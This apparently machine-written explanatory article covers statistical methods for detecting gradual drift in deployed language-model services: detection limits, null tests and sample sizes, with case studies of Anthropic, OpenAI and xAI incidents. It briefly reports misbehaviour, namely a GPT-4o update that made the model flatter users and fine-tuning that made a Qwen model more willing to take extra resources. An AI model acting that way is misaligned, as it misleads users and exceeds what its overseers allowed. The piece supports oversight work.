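# Detecting gradual drift in deployed AI systems: how noise, repeatability and adaptation to measurement limit a monitor

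## What a drift monitor does and what can change in a deployed system

A drift monitor is a program that repeatedly measures an AI system while people are using it, to find out whether the system's behaviour is changing. Companies run services built on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, for months or years and keep altering them after release. Tests done before release describe the system only as it was then. *Gradual drift* is a change in behaviour that builds up in small steps over many measurement periods, or that spreads slowly to a larger share of the system's traffic. It is harder to detect than a breakdown because the change on any single day may be smaller than the normal variation in measurements of an unchanged system.

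In an early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. Performance had changed considerably, sometimes for the worse, and they called for continuous monitoring. Those versions were openly different releases, and drift is harder to detect when a provider changes a service without changing its name.

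### Two hundred questions a day

Suppose a company offers a customer-service chatbot. Every morning a program sends it the same 200 questions, a second language model labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and the program plots the share of acceptable answers. The questions are the *probe set*, the labelling model is the *scorer*, and the plotted share is the *monitoring signal*. The first month's readings, which average 90%, are the *baseline* with which the company compares later readings. One morning after that month, the reading is 86%.

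A drift monitor obtains outputs, scores them, compares the result with the baseline and decides whether to raise an alarm. Each step introduces its own kind of error.

The outputs a monitor collects vary by chance. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same question can get an acceptable answer today and a poor one tomorrow. The outputs can also depend on which machine answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built a monitor of this kind for two small open models, and its readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. Coverage is another source of error, because 200 single questions cannot reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations.

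Scoring introduces labelling errors. When Kaplan's scorer labelled the same 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels matched, so about nine changed. Random changes like these only widen the scatter. A new version of the scorer does more harm, because a stricter one lowers the whole line even when the chatbot hasn't changed. A two-way label is also coarse, so an answer can get worse and still count as acceptable.

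Any error in the baseline affects the comparison. A baseline measured over a few days is a noisy estimate, and if the chatbot was already declining during the first month, 90% is too low a standard.

A monitor can report a change that did not happen (a false positive) or miss one that did (a false negative). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the decision as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters are the same as at the start, in which the detector should keep both error rates low. The company's question is narrower. It may accept any number of changes to the model as long as the share of acceptable answers holds steady, so an alarm for every change would be of little use to it.

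### Repeatability, error rates and the detection limit

*Repeatability* is how closely readings agree when the same system is measured again under the same conditions. A *null test* measures it by comparing two samples from the same unchanged system. For example, the company puts its 200 questions to the chatbot twice on one morning and subtracts one share from the other. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan did this with 40 model configurations and a set of 180 questions. Two samples of one configuration typically differed by about 3 points, although the differences across all 40 averaged only 0.6 points.

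*Reproducibility* is how closely readings agree when the server, the date or the scorer version changes but the system does not. A drift monitor depends on reproducibility because it compares readings from different days. A null test run within a single morning therefore tends to understate the noise in those comparisons.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between one reading and the average of endlessly repeated readings. If every question independently has a 90% chance of an acceptable answer, the standard error of the daily share is about 2.1 points. Suppose the company raises an alarm whenever the share is 86% or lower. An unchanged chatbot will set off that alarm on about 4% of days, or about fifteen *false alarms* a year. If the true share slips to 88%, the alarm will sound on only about one day in five, and each day it doesn't sound is a *miss*.

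The *detection limit* is the smallest true change that a comparison will detect with a stated probability, usually 80% or 95%. For a probability of 80%, this alarm's detection limit is a fall of about 6 points, from 90% to 84%. Lowering the alarm level to 84% would cut false alarms to about two a year but raise the detection limit to about 8 points. With the number of questions fixed and each day judged alone, the company can reduce false alarms only by missing more real falls, and vice versa. Rules that combine evidence over many days can improve this trade-off.

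### What can change while the name stays the same

A public model name refers to a service that the provider assembles from many parts for each request. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists parts including the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message), document retrieval, misuse classifiers, inference settings, serving software and hardware. Providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the name.

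The most obvious thing that can change is the model's weights. In April 2025, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to putting too much emphasis on users' short-term approval, and rolled the update back within four days. The model's name stayed GPT-4o throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

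A business can also change the weights itself by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This can also change the model's behavior on subjects the examples don't cover. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical questions with subtly harmful answers, then asked it whether it would take resources or access beyond what its task needed. It declined less often, by 12 percentage points, than the same model fine-tuned on correct medical answers. A company that retrains its chatbot for one job therefore has reason to keep questions about other subjects in its probe set.

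System prompts are easier to change than weights, and the effect is immediate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A well-intentioned instruction can also do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code, telling it to keep its text short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but when the company ran a broader set of evaluations after complaints, two models dropped by 3% on one of them.

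Two other faults from the same period were in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the clearing repeated at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Neither change affected the programming interface (API) through which outside software calls the models. A monitor that sent its 200 questions straight to the API would have missed both faults, so the probes need to take the same path as users' requests.

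Changes in serving hardware and software are the least visible from outside. OpenAI has attached a code called the system fingerprint to responses to identify the backend configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. They received between 37 and 223 different codes, depending on the name. Even dated snapshots, which OpenAI documents as pinned versions, each returned between 37 and 163.

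A new code does not prove that behaviour has changed, and OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code means. Chauvin and colleagues measured something closer to behaviour. Every hour for more than four months, they recorded the probabilities that 189 model services gave to the first word or word fragment of a reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to be stable. They flagged none in the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. The two studies cover different months, and Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold for flagging a change, so they may have missed smaller shifts. Still, configurations seem to rotate far more often than outputs shift by a large amount. The hourly method also cannot distinguish an infrastructure change from a model update, and two providers whom the team asked would not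 give details.

### When the requests change instead

A company may prefer to score real conversations, since those are what it cares about, but then changes in its users also affect the score. Suppose the chatbot answers 95% of simple requests acceptably and 75% of difficult ones. If one request in ten is difficult, it answers 93% of all requests acceptably. If a new product brings in confused customers and difficult requests rise to three in ten, that share falls to 89%, even though the chatbot answers each kind of request as well as before.

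The overall share is the sum of w × a over all kinds of request, where w is a kind's portion of the traffic and a is the acceptable share within it. A change in behaviour changes the values of a, while a change in demand changes the values of w. The company can separate the two by scoring each kind separately and recombining the results with the baseline values of w, which in this example gives 93% again. This correction depends on how well the requests are sorted into kinds. If the difficult requests have become more difficult, the shift in demand will still look like a decline in the chatbot.

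A fixed probe set avoids the problem because its requests never vary, so the running example uses one. However, it does not measure how the system handles requests that nobody foresaw. If the live signal falls while the probe signal stays steady, the cause may be a change in the users or a fault on a path that the probes do not take.

### Steps, ramps and spreading faults

A step change, such as the GPT-4o update, is the simplest to detect because the whole effect appears at once and is present in every later reading. In a steady ramp, the effect grows a little each period. If the chatbot's share falls by 0.1 points a day, the drop takes 60 days to reach the example's 6-point detection limit. Training pipelines that feed a model's own filtered outputs back into its weights, which Kaplan mentions, could produce this kind of ramp.

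A gradual change in a model's weights may not produce a gradual change in a monitor's readings. Kaplan fine-tuned separate copies of the Qwen model on data in which 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the medical answers were harmful. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of answers in which it declined extra resources fell by about 5, 15, 30 and 43 percentage points. With reasoning on, he detected no drop up to 75% and a drop of about 9 points at 90%. If a provider had moved through these mixtures one after another, a monitor that tested only with reasoning on would have shown no change at first and then a sudden drop near the end.

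A fault can also be severe from the start but affect few people. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how, from August 5, 2025, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. In the running example, 0.8% is one or two questions out of 200. If misrouting halved the chance of an acceptable answer, the daily share of acceptable answers would have fallen by about 0.4 points at first and by about 7 at the peak. The drop would have been too small to detect in the early weeks and only just above the detection limit at the peak, provided the daily run fell within that hour.

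The platform a monitor tested would have mattered as much as the monitor's precision. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to return to the same wrong server. A monitor that asked all its questions in one conversation could therefore have found problems in nearly every answer or in none. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

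A slow decline in a total is weak evidence of a slow cause, because several abrupt changes can add up to something that looks gradual. The three changes to Claude Code in 2026 began on different dates and affected different groups of users, and Anthropic reports that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first the company could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback.

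### The state of practice in 2026

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey of the field by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. They conclude that the need for monitoring after deployment is widely agreed, but that best practices, validated methods and even a shared terminology are still at an early stage.

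They class detecting drift as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring. Even a shift in the incoming data alone can be difficult to recognise, they note. Participants also asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. This is a sensible worry, because a company that repairs its chatbot after every bad reading changes the series it is trying to interpret. The obstacles around drift correspond closely to the steps of the 200-question monitor. Reliable correct answers to score against are often late, expensive or missing. Practitioners lack established baselines and thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review. Tracking over long periods needs extra logging and patience. One participant said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results is extremely important but that people ignore it.

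The survey covers practitioners' reports and the literature up to June 2025. It does not test any method, so it is better evidence of what organisations lack than of what is impossible. Chauvin et al. and Kaplan have since filled part of the gap with null comparisons and measurements of sensitivity, though only for particular signals and, in Kaplan's case, on two small models.

How often to measure remains an open question in the survey. Participants asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to events, and whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. Rao and colleagues also report questions from the literature about what should trigger a new evaluation and when to stop re-evaluating a model. Running the 200-question monitor hourly would have produced a reading in the worst hour of August 31. It would also cost 24 times as much and, with the alarm level left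 at 86%, produce about one false alarm a day.

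## The smallest change one comparison can detect

The company's alarm sounds at 86%, 4 points below the baseline, but a fall must reach 6 points before the alarm has an 80% chance of detecting it. Chemists faced the same gap decades ago when they searched samples for traces of radioactive material. Their calculation applies to an AI monitor with little change, and a company can use it to work out how many scored answers it needs to detect a fall of a given size.

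### Currie's two limits

Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards, noticed that his field used the term "detection limit" in incompatible ways. In *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (1968), he applied eight common definitions to one measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The largest resulting limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest, according to NIST's later account of the paper, which has the same title.

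Currie separated the detection limit, which is a true amount, from the *critical level*, the reading at which a chemist declares a substance present. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot's monitor, although it looks for a fall instead of a rise.

Suppose the chatbot has not changed and its true share of acceptable answers is exactly 90%. With 200 questions, the daily readings follow roughly a bell curve around 90%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. On such a curve, 5% of readings lie more than 1.645 standard errors below the average. If the company accepts a false alarm on 5% of days, it should set the critical level 1.645 × 2.1, or about 3.5 points, below the baseline, at 86.5%. This is close to the alarm level in the example.

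Now suppose the true share really has fallen by 3.5 points. The readings scatter around 86.5%, so about half of them land above the critical level and the monitor misses the fall half the time. To bring misses down to 5%, the true share must lie another 1.645 standard errors below the critical level. Writing σ for the standard error:

critical level = 1.645σ

detection limit = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

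For the chatbot, 3.29σ is about 7 points. A share of 82% scatters more than a share of 90%, but the formula assumes the noise is the same at both. Correcting for this raises the limit to about 8 points.

The critical level is the number to compare a reading with, since the detection limit is meant for planning a monitor. *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2004), a chapter of a radioactivity-laboratory manual hosted by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), warns against the common practice of comparing a reading with the detection limit to decide whether something is present. A company that did this would ignore every reading above 82% and so miss about half of all true falls to 82%.

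The calculation so far treats the baseline as exactly 90%. If the company had only one earlier reading to compare with, both readings would be noisy, and the noise in their difference would be √2 times the noise in a single reading. Currie's multipliers would then become 2.33 and 4.65, or about 5 and 10 points for the chatbot. Averaging thirty daily readings into a baseline removes nearly all of this extra noise, as long as the chatbot held steady during that month.

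The value of 2.1 points for σ assumes that each answer is an independent draw, but real readings can scatter more than that for reasons unrelated to the questions. Where the background varies between measurements, the EPA chapter advises chemistry laboratories to set the critical level from repeated measurements of blanks (samples known to contain none of the substance) under similar conditions. The equivalent for an AI monitor is to repeat null tests on different days and servers. A handful of tests is not enough, because estimating σ from only five readings raises the multiplier for the critical level from 1.645 to 2.13.

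Currie also defined a third level, the signal needed to measure an amount to within about 10%. This level is 10σ, or 21 points for the chatbot. A company can therefore detect that its chatbot has got worse long before it can measure the decline that precisely.

### The usual 2.8 standard errors

Most AI evaluations use different error rates from Currie's. Kaplan defines his *minimum detectable drift* as the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. A two-sided test covers both rises and falls, so it has a 2.5% false-alarm rate in each direction and a critical level of 1.96 standard errors of the difference between the two samples. Detecting a change 80% of the time takes another 0.84 standard errors, which makes the minimum detectable drift 2.8 standard errors.

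This limit is lower than Currie's 3.29 only because a change of that size is missed one time in five, which may be too often for a safety monitor. Kaplan's conversion factors, 1.16 for 90% detection and 1.29 for 95%, raise the multiplier to about 3.2 and 3.6. All these figures are for a single comparison, so a monitor that repeats the comparison every day needs other rules to keep false alarms down.

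The standard error of a share p measured on n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error, and with it the detection limit, takes four times as many answers. Going from 200 questions a day to 800 would cut the chatbot's standard error from 2.1 points to 1.1.

Kaplan measured models' willingness to decline extra resources with 30 separate questions, each in six paraphrases. When the Qwen model reasoned before answering, it declined about 95% of the time, and he could detect a drift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, and for a Llama model, the answers varied more, and the smallest drift he could detect rose to between 6.5 and 11 points. To detect 5 points in those cases, he would need 50 to 140 separate questions. The detection limit shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so lowering it from 10.8 points to 5 takes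 (10.8/5)², or about 4.7, times as many questions, which is about 140. Adding paraphrases would not replace adding questions, because answers to six versions of one question tend to agree and carry less information than answers to six different questions.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results lowers the limit and takes less work than writing new questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example by Miller (2024) in which sampling more responses per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would also make the answers more consistent, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises against it when the deployed system runs at the original temperature.

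Putting the same questions to the old and new versions and comparing the answers one by one also reduces the number of questions needed. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 statistical test for this comparison. The test counts only the questions that one version passes and the other fails, because the rest give no evidence about which version is better. If nothing has really changed, these questions are as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

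Suppose the chatbot's share falls from 90% to 85% on the same 200 questions, with 15 answers getting worse and 5 getting better. An unchanged chatbot would produce a split at least this bad about 2% of the time. Someone who saw only the two totals and treated them as coming from separate sets of questions would put the chance at about 6.5% and would not raise an alarm at the 5% level.

Pairing reduces noise more when flips are rare. In the typical figures Kübler and colleagues give for compressed models, about half the answers are correct and a tenth of all answers flip. Ignoring the pairing then overstates the noise by a factor of 2.2, which is equivalent to throwing away four-fifths of the data. Kübler and colleagues also found that they could shorten one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, by almost half while keeping most of the questions that flip. Shortening a benchmark this way is risky for drift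 monitoring, because a change in training or instructions may show up first on questions that the model used to answer consistently.

With their test, Kübler and colleagues could attribute observed accuracy drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. That figure concerns what Currie calls the critical level, the smallest observed change that counts as a detection. A true drop of 0.3 points would often measure smaller than that and be missed. By Kübler and colleagues' formula, if a tenth of answers flip, detecting a true drop of this size 80% of the time would take about 69,000 questions.

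### Rates close to zero

Many of the behaviours that matter most for safety are rare. Kaplan considers a report that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. The rate more than doubled, but whether that reflects a real change in the model depends on the number of replies.

For two independent samples of n replies each, with true rates p₁ and p₂, a two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs approximately

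n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. Putting in 0.004 and 0.009 gives about 4,000 independent replies in each sample. The reason is easier to see in counts. Among 4,000 replies, one would expect about 16 misaligned ones at the lower rate and 36 at the higher. Among 200 replies, one would expect 0.8 and 1.8, and nobody could tell those apart.

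Detecting a half-point change near 90% is harder still, requiring about 58,000 replies per sample, because a measured share in that range varies more from sample to sample. Rare behaviours are difficult to monitor because the changes that matter are so small. Their measured rates are also sensitive to scoring mistakes. A scorer that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies in both samples would raise the number of replies needed per sample from about 4,000 to about 10,000.

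Detecting a change takes fewer items when the starting rate is already known. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) includes a sample-size calculation for models that label replies as safe or unsafe. Some of these models change about 5% of their labels when rerun with nothing changed. If that 5% is taken as known, detecting an extra 5 points of label changes takes about 185 items, and detecting an extra 3 points takes 477. If the 5% had to be estimated from a second sample of the same size, the formula above would require about 430 items in each sample to detect the 5-point rise.

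Suppose the chatbot gives 200 answers and none discloses another customer's data. If the true rate of disclosure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. From these 200 answers, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1.5%. To lower this bound to 0.1%, it needs 3,000 answers with no disclosures.

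Currie arrived at the same number in 1972 when he calculated the detection limit for a radiation counter with no background. A single count is then enough to declare a detection, so the critical level is zero, and the source must produce 3.00 counts on average for at least one to appear 95% of the time. A rare event that occurs only when something is wrong is therefore far easier to monitor than a small fall in an average. However, the rule holds only if the requests tested are a fair sample of the requests that matter. Asking the same 200 harmless questions every day for a month yields 6,000 clean answers, but these are little evidence of what the chatbot does when someone tries to extract data from it.

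### What "no drift found" leaves open

A comparison may find no drift because its samples were too small. Suppose the company scores two separate samples of 200 answers and gets 90% on the first and 88% on the second. The difference is well within the noise, but the 90% confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data, runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. A report of "no drift" could therefore miss a 7-point fall, which the company would want to know about.

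Kaplan therefore reports each negative result with an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. In this example it is ±7 points. He uses a 90% interval because he runs two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a larger fall and one to rule out a larger rise. The reader can then decide whether an undetected change of that size would matter.

Kaplan's results include a case where a change too small to detect would matter. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, the Qwen model refused 79% of harmful requests, compared with 87% before. An 8-point drop in refusals is worth worrying about, and Kaplan notes that fine-tuning on harmless data is known to weaken them. But his probe set had only 35 harmful requests, and the difference was within the noise. His detection limits for those requests ranged from 11 to 23 points.

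Smaller shifts can be missed in the same way. With reasoning off, Kaplan measured a 5-point fall after training on 25% harmful advice, which was below the 8-point detection limit for that comparison. Alone, it would be weak evidence of a shift, but the much larger falls at higher shares of harmful advice make a real shift quite plausible.

To claim that nothing important has changed, a company has to decide what counts as important before it takes measurements. Otherwise it can pick a tolerance that the data happen to satisfy. Kaplan uses ±5 points as a reference and acknowledges that he did not fix it in advance. Even if the chatbot truly stayed at 90%, the company would need about 620 answers in each sample to have an 80% chance of showing that any change was smaller than 5 points.

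### Faults that affect a small share of requests

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to see in an average. If it lowers the success rate by h on a share f of requests, the overall rate falls by only f × h. The required sample grows roughly with the square of 1/(f × h), so a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes about a hundred times as many answers to detect.

The figures below take their values of f from an incident in August 2025, when Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic has not published how often the misrouted requests failed, so the figures are illustrative. They assume a normal success rate of 90% and use the formula for two independent samples.

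| Share of requests affected | Success rate of affected requests | Overall success rate | Scored requests needed per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | 89.3% | 28,000 |
| 0.8% | 45% | 89.6% | 111,000 |
| 0.8% | 80% | 89.9% | 2.2 million |
| 16% | 0% | 75.6% | 100 |
| 16% | 45% | 82.8% | 350 |
| 16% | 80% | 88.4% | 5,900 |

Even if every misrouted request had failed, a monitor would have needed about 28,000 scored requests from before the fault and as many again from its early stage to detect it at that point. In the worst hour, about 100 would have been enough. Claude almost certainly did not fail every misrouted request, and a smaller drop in the success rate would have been harder to detect. If the wrong servers lowered the success rate only from 90% to 80%, this method could not in practice have detected the early stage.

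Anthropic could have avoided much of the dilution by recording which group of servers handled each request and comparing the groups directly. A drop from 90% to 45% within one group would show up in perhaps fifteen or twenty scored requests from each group. An outside customer usually can't see which servers answered. The size of the effect also depends on whether a monitor counts requests or users. Anthropic reports that about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of users affected was much larger than the share of requests, because each user sends many requests.

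### The three faults of August and September 2025

The routing fault was one of three that overlapped, and it lasted about six weeks. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, and the rollout reached its own platform and Google's by September 16 and Amazon's by September 18.

On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers that used Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some outputs. The models occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

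The third fault came from a rewrite of the code that chooses each next word. Anthropic's account dates the rewrite to both August 25 and August 26. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable words. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until the rewrite removed that workaround. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12 after users reported matching problems. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

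Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and releasing changes to small groups first, but these checks missed the problems users were reporting. Its admission that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations best fits the early weeks of the routing fault, when too small a share of requests was affected for an ordinary test to distinguish the loss of quality from chance. Even then, noise was not the only reason the checks missed the fault. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that its earlier tests did not follow the same routes as users' requests.

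The failure to detect the corrupted outputs is better described as a gap in coverage. Thai characters almost never appear in a normal answer to an English question, so by the rule of three a monitor would need only about 3/r answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one that contains them, where r is the share of answers that do. If r were 0.8%, that would be 375 answers instead of tens of thousands. But the monitor has to check for such characters, and Anthropic added a test for them only after the incident.

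The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). It also depended on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an engineer who tried a user's failing prompt and got a good answer had very little evidence that the fault was absent.

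Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately link them to what looked like a routine load-balancing change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Besides running evaluations in production, the company said it had developed more sensitive ones that better separate working from broken systems, and that it would build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It gave no detection limits for the new evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how small a fault they would now detect.

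### The three Claude Code changes of 2026

Seven months later, on April 23, 2026, Anthropic published a second postmortem, about the three changes to Claude Code. The lower default for reasoning lasted from March 4 to April 7, the bug that kept clearing old reasoning from March 26 to April 10, and the instruction to keep text short from April 16 to April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that neither the company's internal evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product caught any of them.

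This is not quite right for the lower reasoning default. Anthropic writes that its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting and much shorter waits for most tasks. The company thought the loss worth accepting, but users disagreed, and it restored a higher default. A better detection limit would not have prevented this, because Anthropic had detected the loss but misjudged how much it mattered.

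The reasoning bug is the clearest case of missing coverage. It got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and staff use. Idle sessions triggered it, and a probe set that always starts fresh sessions includes none of them. The share f in the dilution formula is then zero, so adding questions cannot reveal the fault. After users complained, an unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce. The display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

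The instruction about length limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's earlier tests had missed the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It found the drop when it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each did.

Anthropic's account suggests that the drop was missed because the evaluation that showed it was not run before release. Noise may also have contributed. If 3% means 3 percentage points and about half of the tasks succeed, detecting the drop takes about 4,400 independent runs of each version, or about 870 tasks if both versions attempt the same ones and their results differ on a tenth of them. Anthropic does not say how large its evaluations were. It also gives no margin of error for the 3%, and anyone who runs many evaluations will eventually find a drop in one of them by chance. Chance is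 a less likely explanation here because scores on the same evaluation fell for two models.

An outside monitor would have been unlikely to detect the effect of the length instruction during the four days it was in place. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and combines the results by week and month. If about half of the tasks succeed, detecting a 3-point drop from a precisely known baseline could take up to about 2,200 runs, or six weeks at that rate.

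Stella Laurenzo instead examined records of ordinary use. According to InfoQ, her audit covered 6,852 Claude Code session files and more than 234,000 tool calls, which are individual actions such as reading a file or running a command. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit, though the symptoms match the causes the company found. Records of real sessions also include the long, interrupted ones that a probe set may leave out.

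Anthropic's remedies mostly address coverage. It said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, with further tests of what individual lines do. It planned to improve its code-review tool as well. When Anthropic later tested the tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

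Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. A gradual rollout limits the harm, but it also makes a fault harder to detect in the overall success rate. If 5% of users receive a version with a success rate 3 points lower, the overall rate falls by only 0.15 points. To detect the fault, the company has to score the new version's traffic separately and compare it with the old version's over the same days.

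## Why readings differ when nothing has changed

The chatbot's standard error of 2.1 points assumes 200 independent answers with equal chances of success. In practice, some questions are harder than others, answers to paraphrases of one question tend to be right or wrong together, and a busy server may return slightly different answers from an idle one. Asking more questions reduces only some of this noise, so a company should find out where its noise comes from before it pays for a larger probe set.

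### Random answers and the choice of questions

Most later work on the statistics of AI evaluation starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats each score as the average the model would reach on that question over endless tries, plus the random deviation of a single try. The variance of a reading (the square of its standard error) then also has two parts, one from chance variation within each question and one from which questions are in the set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise.

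A question that the chatbot answers acceptably with probability p has a within-question variance of p(1 − p). This is zero for a question it always gets right and highest, at 0.25, for one it gets right half the time. Suppose the chatbot always gets 160 of its 200 questions right and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its average score is 90%, but only the results for those 40 questions vary from day to day. The average within-question variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the standard error of a daily reading is √(0.05/200), or about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 if every question had a 90% chance of being answered acceptably.

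The rest of the 2.1 points is uncertainty from the choice of questions. A different set of 200 might have included 50 hard ones and produced a lower average. This uncertainty doesn't affect the readings while the company keeps its probe set fixed, but it matters when the company wants to generalize to its customers' questions or replaces old probes with new ones.

Asking each question k times and averaging the scores divides the within-question variance by k. Further repetition helps little once most of the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. Where the answer is a single token (a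 word or word fragment), such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, Miller recommends scoring the probability the model gives to the right token, which removes the within-question variance entirely.

He advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose. At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, so a 60% chance of answering "true" becomes a certainty. In his example of true/false questions with evenly spread chances of success, this removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average score. If the chances run from one-third to 100%, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a benchmark of questions about computer code. Most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was about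 the same.

Sampling at temperature 0 can also hide drift. Suppose the model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly falls from 90% to 60%. A monitor that samples at the normal temperature can detect the decline, but at temperature 0 the model still answers correctly every time, so the score doesn't change until the chance falls below 50%.

### Identical requests and rounding errors

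Even at temperature 0, online services return different answers to identical requests. The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

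Rounding makes readings differ only when the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes the reordering to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software may group the additions differently when the batch size changes. The post gives this as the main reason nearly all such services are inconsistent, since batch size varies with the load on the servers (quoted in Willison, 2025). This applies to ordinary processors and Google's TPUs as well as to graphics chips (GPUs).

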